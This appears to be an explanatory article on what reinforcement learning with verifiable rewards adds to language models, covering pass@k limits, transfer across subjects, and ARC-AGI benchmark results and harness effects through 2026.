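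Some of the apparent gains may have come from better formatting. The starting model often wrote its answers in a form that the checking program didn't accept, such as putting spaces between the letters of a palindrome. ProRL had learned the expected form in training on these puzzles. Wu and colleagues corrected for many such mismatches, but they still list formatting as a possible source of the lasting gains.

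Of the 48 new questions, 39 were outside mathematics. The base model's familiarity with the material may explain this. A model that has read a lot of mathematics can already produce most of the solutions it is capable of before RLVR, so there are few left for RLVR to add. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) also links the benefits of long training to domains where the base model struggles at first. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) concludes that the severity of the limit depends on the base model, the task and the length of training.

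Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) targeted the unsolved problems directly in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They gave each of five models 256 attempts at every training problem and sorted the problems by how many attempts the first success took. A stronger model then wrote solutions to 20 problems at or just past the limit of what the model being trained could solve. The researchers trained the model to imitate these solutions, then used RLVR on a mixture of problems chosen to include enough that it could sometimes solve. They repeated the whole cycle three times.

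On the test problems, the new models' average pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than the base models', while ordinary RLVR lowered the average by half a point. Of the 538 cases in which a base model had failed all 256 attempts, the new models solved 226. They also failed 38 cases that the base models had solved, so total failures fell to 350.

This result is compatible with a ceiling, because the stronger model's solutions are a form of distillation, which Yue and colleagues had already found to add abilities. The main comparison doesn't separate the teacher's contribution from that of the better-chosen practice problems. But it suggests that a little outside help has a large effect when it is at the right level of difficulty. One of the comparison runs is harder to reconcile with a ceiling, because ordinary RLVR, with no teacher, raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on the 2025 AIME problems from 12.2%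 to 36.7%, slightly more than the curriculum did.

### New skills from more reliable old ones

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, argue that a model can gain an ability without learning any new step. Suppose a problem takes five steps, and the model gets each one right 30% of the time. If errors are independent, the chance of a complete solution is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.3^5 ≈ 0.0024

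Suppose a problem takes five steps and a model gets each step right 30% of the time, independently of the others. Its chance of solving the problem is 0.3^5 ≈ 0.0024, or about one success in 412 attempts. In a test with 128 attempts, the model would have a 73% chance of failing every time, and a researcher would then record the problem as unsolvable. If training raises the accuracy of each step to 70%, the chance of solving the problem becomes 0.7^5 ≈ 0.168, or about one success in six attempts. Slightly more than doubling the accuracy of each step makes the model 69 times as likely to solve the problem.

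To test this, Wang and colleagues invented four small systems of rules, based on things like the rotors of a cipher machine and the moves of a Rubik's cube. They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models only on single operations, then tested them on chains of two to five. Of the chains that a base model had failed in all 128 attempts, the trained model solved 22.6% at least one time in eight. Its average success rate on those chains was 60%.

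Multiplying the accuracies on separate steps also predicted success on whole chains fairly well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. However, some Llama and Gemma models got worse at operations they had already mastered. RLVR maximises the average reward, so an update can weaken one skill if others gain more.

Two other studies support the idea that practice on small combinations helps with larger ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that the second needed the answer to the first. A model with 4 billion weights that practised on these pairs solved 69% of three-part problems, compared with 40% after RLVR on single problems. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used Countdown, a game about combining given numbers to reach a target. Their models learned to handle more numbers than they had practised with, and produced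 solutions with structures they hadn't seen in training.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues would describe this as improving a known method, and their single-method models show the limit of such improvement. A chain of steps has zero probability if any necessary step does, however good the other steps become.

Researchers disagree less on this question than they seem to. If a base model solves a problem on 0.24% of attempts, the problem counts as unsolvable in a test with 128 attempts, but the model would have a 91% chance of solving it at least once in 1,000 attempts. Researchers could therefore use the same problem as an example of a new ability or as proof that the base model already had it.

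The view that reinforcement learning brings out old abilities is hard to defend for longer problems. If a problem has 20 steps and the base model gets each one right 30% of the time, it would need about 29 billion attempts on average to solve the problem. A trained model that gets each step right 95% of the time would succeed on more than a third of its attempts. Saying that the base model could already solve the problem would be true but not very useful.

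### Does a one-in-a-thousand success count as an ability?

Pass@k has a mathematical defect at large k. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which approaches 1 as k grows for any p above zero. Language models assign some probability to almost any text, so with unlimited attempts nearly every model would solve nearly every problem. A ceiling on a model's abilities is therefore meaningful only for a stated number of attempts.

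*Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which guessing alone is enough to find the right answers. An untrained model reached 100% on a set of probability questions after 8,192 attempts, but the set had only 30 different answers. Picking among the 30 at random would find the right one within 256 attempts more than 99.9% of the time. AIME is harder to guess because its answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, but random picks would still find the right answer to about 23% of its problems within 256 attempts.

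Dragoi and colleagues instead count the problems that a model solves in at least a given share of its attempts. They trained a model with 7 billion weights on one set of mathematics problems and tested it on different ones. Before training, the model solved 14.9% of the test problems in at least a fifth of its attempts, but only 1.1% in at least four fifths. Ordinary RLVR raised these figures to 22.7% and 12.0%. By this measure, the trained model's skills were both broader and more dependable.

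Equal numbers of attempts aren't always a fair comparison either. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the trained model's answers were twice as long as the base model's, so 128 attempts by the trained model used about as many tokens as 256 by the base model. With those numbers of attempts, the trained model scored 57.1% and the base model 61.6%, so the base model looks better at equal tokens than at equal attempts. ProRL's training instead shortened answers on mathematics benchmarks from about 10,400 tokens to 6,500, so equal attempts gave its starting model more computation.

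None of these models has more than 32 billion weights, and many of the training runs were short. In Wu and colleagues' data, larger models gained and lost fewer questions. A model with 1.5 billion weights gained 36 and lost 163, while one with 14 billion gained 8 and lost 23 on a slightly smaller test. Larger models had fewer unsolved questions to begin with, so it would be risky to extend the trend to the strongest systems, including those behind the mathematical proofs of 2026. Outsiders can't run the comparison on most of those systems because the companies don't release the base models.

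Frontier training also differs in kind from the experiments above, in which a model writes one answer and receives one score. An agent instead runs code, reads the error message and tries again, so an attempt can include information that was never in the base model's weights. Yue and colleagues suggested this kind of training as a way past the limit they found.

A rare correct answer is useful only if someone can recognise it. A computer can check every candidate for a formal proof, so a model that is right once in a thousand attempts may be all a mathematician needs. A patient given a thousand different diagnoses has no such checker, so for that patient a model with the same success rate is no better than one that can't diagnose the illness.

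## Does skill in mathematics and code carry over to other subjects?

RLVR relies heavily on mathematics and programming, so its wider usefulness depends largely on transfer, which means improving at one kind of task by training on another. A model that practises algebra might get better at another subject, such as medicine. It might also solve harder algebra problems than it practised on, or complete a week's work after practising on tasks that take minutes. Success at one of these doesn't guarantee success at the others. For example, a model that writes excellent short programs may still fail at a large project.

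### Learning from rewards and learning by imitation

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 reasoning models and found that most of those that did well at mathematics did not carry their gains over to other subjects. The training method predicted transfer better than the model's size or family. Models trained with reinforcement learning usually improved in other subjects too, while those trained to imitate worked solutions often got worse at ordinary language tasks.

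To isolate the effect of the training method, the researchers trained copies of one base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics questions. They rewarded one copy for each correct final answer and trained another to imitate a larger model's correct solutions.

| Test (% correct) | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average of four tests | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
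| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Spotting false answers (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

A likely reason is that reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers, while imitation pushes it towards someone else's wording at every token, even where the wording doesn't matter. The measurements fit this explanation. On mathematics questions, the model's internal activity shifted less than half as far under reinforcement learning as under imitation, and the words that reinforcement learning affected most were logical ones such as "But" and "So".

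### The same problems, opposite effects

A larger experiment gave more mixed results. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained both Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on 48,000 mathematics problems from Huan and colleagues' collection, then tested them on four mathematics benchmarks and 14 others. On eight of the 14 non-mathematics benchmarks, one model improved and the other got worse.

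| Test (%) | Qwen, before → after | Gemma, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 50.0 → 63.5 | 76.5 → 68.1 |
| Calling software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
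| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |

The two models aren't fully comparable, because Google had already trained Gemma to follow instructions, while the Qwen model was a base model with more room to improve. Gemma also learned little mathematics, so it had little to transfer. Even so, its scores for tool use and for common sense about time moved eight or nine points in opposite directions, much more than its mathematics score did.

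The two studies also disagree about Qwen, although they used the same base model and the same source of problems. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised the model's score at spotting false answers by five points, while Cheng and colleagues found that it lowered the score by nearly seven. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 10.7% on the planning test in Huan and colleagues' study and 54.3% in Cheng and colleagues' study. This gap probably comes from differences in prompting or scoring. It matters because the planning test supplied about two thirds of the average gain that Huan and colleagues reported on non-mathematical reasoning.

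Some of the losses are easy to understand from the answers. One tool-use problem asked for five facts about axolotls. The base model wrote a single correct request to a fact-finding tool. The trained model wrote the same request but then simulated the rest of the exchange and repeated the request, so it failed. Such habits do no harm in a long mathematical solution but can cause failure in a task that requires one exact command.

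Imitation again did more damage. Gemma's scores fell on all 14 non-mathematical tests and Qwen's fell on ten. Both models dropped to zero on one science test, but Qwen's score on GPQA, another science test, rose by nearly 14 points. Qwen clearly hadn't lost its scientific knowledge, so it had probably stopped answering the first test in the required form.

### Choosing a strategy and carrying it out

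Cheng and colleagues explain the mixed results with a model of reasoning in two stages. The language model first chooses a strategy and then executes it. Its chance of solving a problem is therefore

P(correct) = sum over the strategies that work of P(choosing it) × P(executing it correctly)

Training on one problem also changes the choice of strategy on others, to a degree that depends on their overlap, a measure of how similarly the network represents the two problems. For two strategies, A and B, and one practice problem, the rule is

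new odds of A over B = old odds × (factor by which training changed the odds on the practice problem)^overlap

Suppose A is solving by algebra and B is checking cases one by one. On the practice problem, the model at first chooses each half the time. Algebra earns more reward, so training raises its share to 90%, which multiplies its odds by nine. Suppose the model originally chose algebra 40% of the time on each of two new problems, both with an overlap of 1. The odds of algebra on each rise from 2:3 to 6:1, so the model now chooses it 86% of the time.

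If the model executes either strategy correctly 80% of the time, its success rate on a new problem that needs algebra rises from 32% to 69%. On a new problem that needs case-checking, its success rate drops from 48% to 11%, because it seldom uses that strategy, though it can still check cases as well as before. With an overlap of 0.5, the odds of choosing algebra would only triple, and the success rate on the case-checking problem would drop to 27%. With no overlap, neither success rate would change.

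The same mechanism affects coverage, meaning pass@k with many attempts. With an 11% success rate per attempt, a model will almost certainly solve the problem at least once in 1,024 attempts. But if training had raised algebra's share on the practice problem to 99.99%, the model would have only about a 12% chance of solving the case-checking problem at least once in 1,024 attempts. Conversely, if a problem needs a strategy that the base model rarely tries, training that favours this strategy can make the problem solvable in practice. Training can therefore raise or lower coverage without adding or removing any strategies.

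In the experiment, training on mathematics raised coverage on some tests and lowered it on others. Qwen's coverage, the share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts, rose from 34% to 51% on BoxNet, a puzzle about moving coloured boxes to their targets. It reached 67% when the training also included 5,000 programming problems. Yet coverage fell from 97.8% to 96.6% on MATH500 and from 90% to 83% on the 2024 AIME competition, even though the model got more of these problems right on one attempt. This agrees with Yue and colleagues' findings. On the 2025 AIME, coverage rose for Qwen and fell for Gemma.

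The AIME changes are weak evidence. Each amounts to two problems out of 30, and most of Qwen's depend on one to three correct answers in 1,024 attempts. BoxNet is better evidence. On one of its problems, Gemma had no correct answers in 1,024 attempts before training and 749 afterwards.

To check whether strategies shift, the researchers had another AI model sort Qwen's solutions to 240 questions by their main idea. The average number of strategies per question, over 16 attempts, fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. However, 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that was missing from the base model's 16 attempts at that question. These strategies may not be new, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 attempts.

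The two-stage model assumes a fixed library of strategies, so it can't be used to determine whether training ever produces a new one. It is also more useful for explaining results than for forecasting them, because nobody has a list of the strategies that a real task needs. The researchers also made forecasts by fitting curves to the first 200 training steps. These curves predicted mathematics scores well up to step 350 but were less reliable for programming and planning.

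### Harder problems of the same kind

Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, tested whether a model keeps a good strategy even within one kind of problem. In their puzzles, the model reads a short program that transforms strings of digits, sees an output, and has to find inputs that produce it. It can either work backwards through the program (derivation) or guess whole strings and test them (enumeration).

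A model with 7 billion weights was trained on 18 programs, with outputs of four to six digits and two answers required per puzzle. On six new programs under the same conditions, it was about 90% accurate and used derivation 85% of the time. It had learned a sound method that carried over to programs it had never seen.

In harder versions of the puzzles, accuracy stayed above 80% when the model was asked for three to six answers. It fell further with longer outputs, and was 6% when the input and output had different lengths. On the three hardest sets, the model used derivation less than half the time. In most of its failures, it listed candidates until it ran out of tokens. Enumeration is impractical for long strings because there are 100,000 possible five-digit strings but 10 billion ten-digit ones.

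Pang and Wang largely fixed this by replacing half of the practice puzzles with ones that had exactly one answer. The new puzzles resembled the hard tests less than the old ones did and weren't clearly more difficult, yet the model's use of derivation on the hard tests nearly doubled and its accuracy rose substantially. Guessing sometimes earns a reward when a puzzle has many answers but hardly ever does when it has only one, so training on single-answer puzzles favours derivation more strongly.

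However, when one-answer puzzles made up three quarters of the mix, the model used derivation even more but made more mistakes in carrying it out, and it was less accurate than with an even mix. Choosing a strategy and executing it can fail separately, as in Cheng and colleagues' two-stage model.

In the model trained without one-answer puzzles, the researchers could also partly predict the strategy from the network's internal activity before it had written any reasoning. In the other model, they could do so only after it had analysed the program. The first model seems to have been choosing by habit. The experiment used only one type of puzzle and a small model, but it shows that high accuracy on new examples doesn't prove that a method will work on harder problems.

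### Between checkable and open-ended subjects

Mathematics and conversation differ much more than short and long puzzles do. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) separates the questions a model practises on from the way its answers earn a reward, two things that usually change together. The study trained copies of a model with 4 billion weights on 5,000 questions each, using either an answer check or a reward model to provide the reward.

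| Practice questions and reward | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, answer check | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Half mathematics, half chat, reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

The conversation score is the share of comparisons, adjusted for length, in which a judge prefers the model's answer to a reference answer. Training on chat improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did, though it helped a little less on the hardest competition problems. Training on mathematics also improved conversation, but only about half as much as training on chat did. More data didn't close the gap. An existing model trained on 230,000 checkable questions from many subjects scored 30.3.

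Yin and colleagues found that about 1,000 questions were enough for most of the gains in mathematics and programming. If a little practice on almost anything produces the same improvement, the improvement does transfer, but much of what transfers is probably a general habit of working carefully that draws on what the base model already knew. Reasoning errors on MATH500 fell from 26.6% to about 20%, so the gain didn't come only from tidier answers.

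The conversation scores need some caution because the judge was another language model, which may favor the same kinds of answers as the reward model. The chat-trained model still clearly led on a second test with scores adjusted for length and formatting (77.0 against 62.8).

The best subject to train a model on depends on what it will be tested on. In *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026), a small model trained on 100 text-based games scored 63.5% on a separate collection of reasoning puzzles, higher than copies trained on mathematics or code. This may be because games have more in common with puzzles than mathematics and code do.

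### Models that train on everything

The leading companies train each model on many subjects, which makes transfer less necessary but creates other problems. Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, trained models on mathematics and chat, either in turn or together, and neither approach matched specialists trained on one subject. A model that learned mathematics first scored 9.6 points lower on chat than a chat specialist. One that learned chat first scored only 1.3 points lower on mathematics than a mathematics specialist, but it lost much of its chat ability when it went on to learn mathematics.

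This happens because weight changes that help one subject can oppose those that help another. The researchers compared the two sets of changes within each part of the network and removed the conflicting component, which raised average scores by more than four points. The conflict isn't inevitable, because Yin and colleagues' even mixture kept nearly all of its gains in mathematics when a single reward model scored everything.

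At first sight, the results of commercial models suggest strong transfer, because a model that is good at one kind of task is usually good at others. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank models, using a correlation that is 1 if the two orders are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

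But part of this pattern arises because some benchmarks include models released years apart, and a 2025 model beats one from 2019 at nearly everything, whatever the reason. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives two explanations for the pattern. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on every task, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and companies raise them all at once by paying for training on each. Both worlds would produce nearly the same scores.

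The differences between companies are a small piece of evidence for the contingent world. A general factor accounts for about half of the variation in scores. The next largest pattern mostly distinguished Anthropic's Claude models, which were better at acting as agents and worse at vision and advanced mathematics. This matches Anthropic's emphasis on coding agents at the time. If skill at coding automatically brought skill at mathematics, that gap shouldn't have existed. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that the gap was closing by May 2026, with the two most recent models in its comparison within a point of their expected level in mathematics. That could mean better transfer or just more training on mathematics.

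Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's general index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason. The improvement is broad across the tests in the index, but many of them have checkable answers. Hong found that six models, including the two at the top of the index, fell below the standard of an employee on real office work. Models can also lag in perception. In 2025, when one AI system earned a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the best model on a clock-reading test was right 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people, according to R&D World's *Stanford HAI 2026 AI Index*.

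### From short tasks to long ones

Small gains in the reliability of each step compound over a long task, which is a reason to expect transfer from short tasks to long ones. If a model can't recover from mistakes, raising its accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% lets it finish a 1,000-step task about as often as it used to finish a 100-step one.

Real projects don't follow this arithmetic exactly. An agent can notice and fix its mistakes, but it also has to decide what to do next and keep track of what it has done. Short exercises give it little practice at either. Knowing the science wasn't enough to do one longer task in 2025. R&D World reported that the top model scored 93% on GPQA's science questions that year, while the best systems scored below 20% at reproducing the results of astrophysics papers.

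Models have since become much better at long tasks. MirrorCode tests whether they can rebuild existing programs from scratch, some of them tens of thousands of lines long, and lets them work for weeks without help. The best score in July 2026 was 56%, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were progressing fast and getting harder to measure.

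Such results show that reasoning models can do long tasks, but not whether they learned to from training on short tasks or on long ones, since companies can train on both. Surge AI, which sells training data, trained a model on long workplace tasks and reported gains on three benchmarks that weren't part of the training. The training collection was named after one of these benchmarks, Toolathlon, so the tasks in the two were probably similar in style. The model completed essentially none of Toolathlon's office tasks before the training and 16.5% of them on the first attempt afterwards.

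## Can they work out a task they have never seen?

François Chollet wanted to separate intelligence from practised skill, so he designed a test that nobody should be able to prepare for. The 2019 test, now named ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles made of small coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, typically three, in which the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to complete a pattern or to let objects fall as if under gravity. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

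Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old puzzles shouldn't help. Three examples are also too few for a network to learn a pattern in the usual way. The puzzles assume very little knowledge. A solver needs to know that objects persist, that one shape can be inside another, and how to count. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) note in *ARC Prize 2025* that children typically know this before age four. A person and a model therefore start with the same relevant knowledge, and a difference in their scores should come from how well they handle something new.

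### How the first two tests wore out

The winner of the first public contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles with a program that tried combinations of handwritten operations until one fitted the examples. Language models without reasoning did badly on ARC-AGI-1 regardless of size, and still did in March 2026, according to the technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). This was good evidence that the puzzles tested something other than knowledge. Scores rose when systems began to adapt to each puzzle. One contest entry in 2024 reached 53.5% by adjusting a model's weights on each puzzle's examples, and OpenAI's early reasoning model o3 scored much higher at the end of that year.

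ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It has the same format but needs longer chains of reasoning, and an average puzzle takes people about five minutes instead of 30 seconds. By that December, the highest score ARC Prize (2025) had verified for a commercial model was 37.6%. Seven months later, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 90.4%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

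By then the puzzles were partly familiar. ARC's files store each colour as a digit, and the prompt that ARC Prize gave Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think contained only digits, with no mention of ARC or colours. Yet the model wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning, correctly matching the digits to ARC's colours. Chollet and colleagues conclude that its training data included a lot of ARC material. They could not tell how much this familiarity helped or whether Google intended it, and the evidence doesn't show that the model had seen the private test puzzles.

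A company could prepare much more thoroughly without seeing the private puzzles. The *ARC-AGI-3* report describes a loop in which a model invents puzzles, solves them, checks the solutions and trains on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, few rules in a new puzzle would be new to the model. A specialised system can also score well without being general. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million weights, trained only on ARC data. It solved about 76% of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles but only 17% of those in ARC-AGI-2.

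### A game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player may be able to use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing explains what these controls do or how to win. A model is told only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to submit a move. The designers left out letters, digits and conventions such as green for "go".

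In the game cd82, for example, one key turns a container and another dips it in paint or pours. The player has to discover both effects, notice a pattern in the top left corner and realise that the aim is to copy it. Until then, the player has no reason to turn the container the right way before dipping it. The first level of each game is easy enough to win by luck, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. In ARC Prize's checks, a program pressing keys at random for a million steps could not beat any level after the first.

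ARC Prize published 25 of the games and kept 110 private. The private ones are harder and deliberately differ from the public ones, so that practicing on the public games is of limited use. Official scores for commercial models come from 55 of the private games.

### How the scoring works

The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people who are also playing for the first time:

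level score = (human actions ÷ model's actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for as long as it likes between them. The game's score is an average in which level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. Suppose a model plays a game with five levels as follows:

| Level (and weight) | Human actions | Model's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
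|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 0.64 | 2.56 |
| 5 | 50 | not finished | 0 | 0 |

The weights add up to 15, so the model scores 7.06/15, or 47%. It could not have scored more than 10/15, or 67%, however quickly it played the first four levels, because a second cap limits each game's score to the weighted share of levels finished. The final result is the average score over all games.

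Squaring the ratio of human actions to model actions makes the scores look low. A model that finishes a level in five times as many actions as a person gets 4% for it, which a reader could mistake for a 4% success rate. ARC Prize stops a model at that point, so 4% is the lowest score for a finished level. A model that finished every level that slowly would score about 4% overall, so a score below 1% means that the model also left levels unfinished.

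### Which humans?

ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public in San Francisco, paying them roughly $130 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they solved. It often says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people finished each one. The results in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* add up to 145 solves in 342 attempts at the public games, or 42%. All ten players finished the easiest game, but only two of 14 finished one of the hardest. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed* makes a similar complaint about the previous test, saying that its author knows of no one who has solved all 120 semi-private puzzles.

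Critics also objected to the number of actions used as the human baseline. At launch, it came from the second-best of ten players, and a model got no extra credit for using fewer, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. In April, ARC Prize switched to the median player and raised the maximum level score from 1 to 1.15, which added about half a point to scores. The new baseline is still demanding because the median only includes players who finished the level.

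### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

| Model | Date (2026) | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (best at launch) | March | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.4% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | |

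The Fable 5.2 figure comes from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a report on ARC Prize's December results. Reports in November gave 79%. In the more generous harness, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median player on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

A leading model tends either to misunderstand a game and fail or to understand it and play about as efficiently as a person. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected models to need much more exploration than people even once they could win. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports the same pattern in an agent that finished 143 of the 183 public levels in one run. On the levels it finished, its median action count was 23% below the human baseline. The paper argues that perception limits scores more than planning does.

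### What the May models got wrong

ARC Prize went through 160 recorded games and reasoning logs for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. AI agents reviewed them first, and people checked the findings.

The most common failure was noticing an effect without working out how to use it. In cd82, Claude Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth step that one key turned the container, and by its sixth that another handled the paint. It never combined the two into a plan for copying the pattern, and it scored zero.

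Models also mistook new games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle, and wasted its moves testing that idea. Its training data did harm here, because a slight visual resemblance led it to apply the wrong rules.

Even winning a level could leave a model with the wrong idea of how a game worked. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of another game in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The level was easy enough to finish despite this mistake. The second level required pushing and matching shapes, but the model kept clicking on targets until it ran out of moves.

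Opus 4.7 quickly settled on a theory and stuck to it even when it was wrong, while GPT-5.5 often thought of the right theory but didn't commit to it. In one game, GPT-5.5 identified a mirror effect, then went on to consider theories based on Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

### What the harness changes

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) offers another explanation for some of this confusion. The standard harness discarded the model's hidden reasoning after every move, so the model could see its past moves and the brief notes in its replies, but not the thinking that had led to them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. A screen has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record could hold only about 40 screens.

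A model in this position has to interpret the game from scratch on every move, which may be partly why GPT-5.5 kept returning to theories it had already considered. The researchers turned on two settings that OpenAI's products use. One keeps the hidden reasoning, and the other, compaction, replaces old material with a summary instead of deleting it. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

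ARC Prize now reports results from both kinds of harness. It ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, including these three:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In the standard harness, a little hidden reasoning produced worse results than none. This may be because a model without hidden reasoning thinks in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. With reasoning off, the other harness should also have little hidden reasoning to preserve, so most of the 61-point gap in that row probably comes from that harness's better record of the game so far.

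TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that 99.9% is the score of an assembled system, and that many reports wrongly compare it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The fair comparison is between 62.7% and 7.8%. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that score for Claude Opus 5, a weaker model that scored only 30.2% in the standard harness. If software can add about 70 points, it may be doing some of the remembering and organising that the test is supposed to measure.

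The case for the higher score starts with the fact that human players kept their thoughts between moves. The settings that OpenAI used contain no information about the games, and customers can use them for any task. Chollet accepts such settings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, as long as testers report them and the cost. He rules out harnesses built for the benchmark. In an earlier experiment that supports this distinction, a handcrafted harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. Astra's harness, by contrast, worked on nearly all of the private games.

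The second argument is stronger on whether a model can learn an unfamiliar game. The standard harness is useful for comparing companies under equal conditions, but it makes the model forget in a way that would handicap a person too. Even with that handicap, Astra's 62.7% is above the 48% that OpenAI estimates for the average human tester, and that estimate is for the easier public games.

### The notation Astra invented

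In the standard harness, Astra could keep only what it chose to write down, and it developed a compact notation for its notes. One note, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", recorded the turn, the player's position, that the player was carrying nothing, and the direction it faced. Another, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", gave a three-step plan for two mechanisms, identified by their colours, 8 and 10. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models, but Astra's were more precise and held more information. Claude Opus 5 had already written equations for reflections in July.

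These notes are evidence of the step that the May models kept missing, from noticing isolated effects to forming a set of rules that can support a plan. When ARC Prize let Astra run code, Astra turned the rules into software. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and for moving patrols. Another program compared predictions with what happened in the game. The human testers had no such tools, so results from this setup aren't comparable with theirs.

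### What a perfect score leaves out

ARC Prize describes the benchmark as tightly bounded in scope and format. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, and every game has a definite goal. The benchmark therefore "does not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world", according to ARC Prize. A new employee, for example, often has to decide which goal is worth pursuing and may never find out whether a different choice would have been better.

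Action counts also don't measure thinking or cost. A model can consider thousands of possible moves before making one, and the count includes only the move it makes. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

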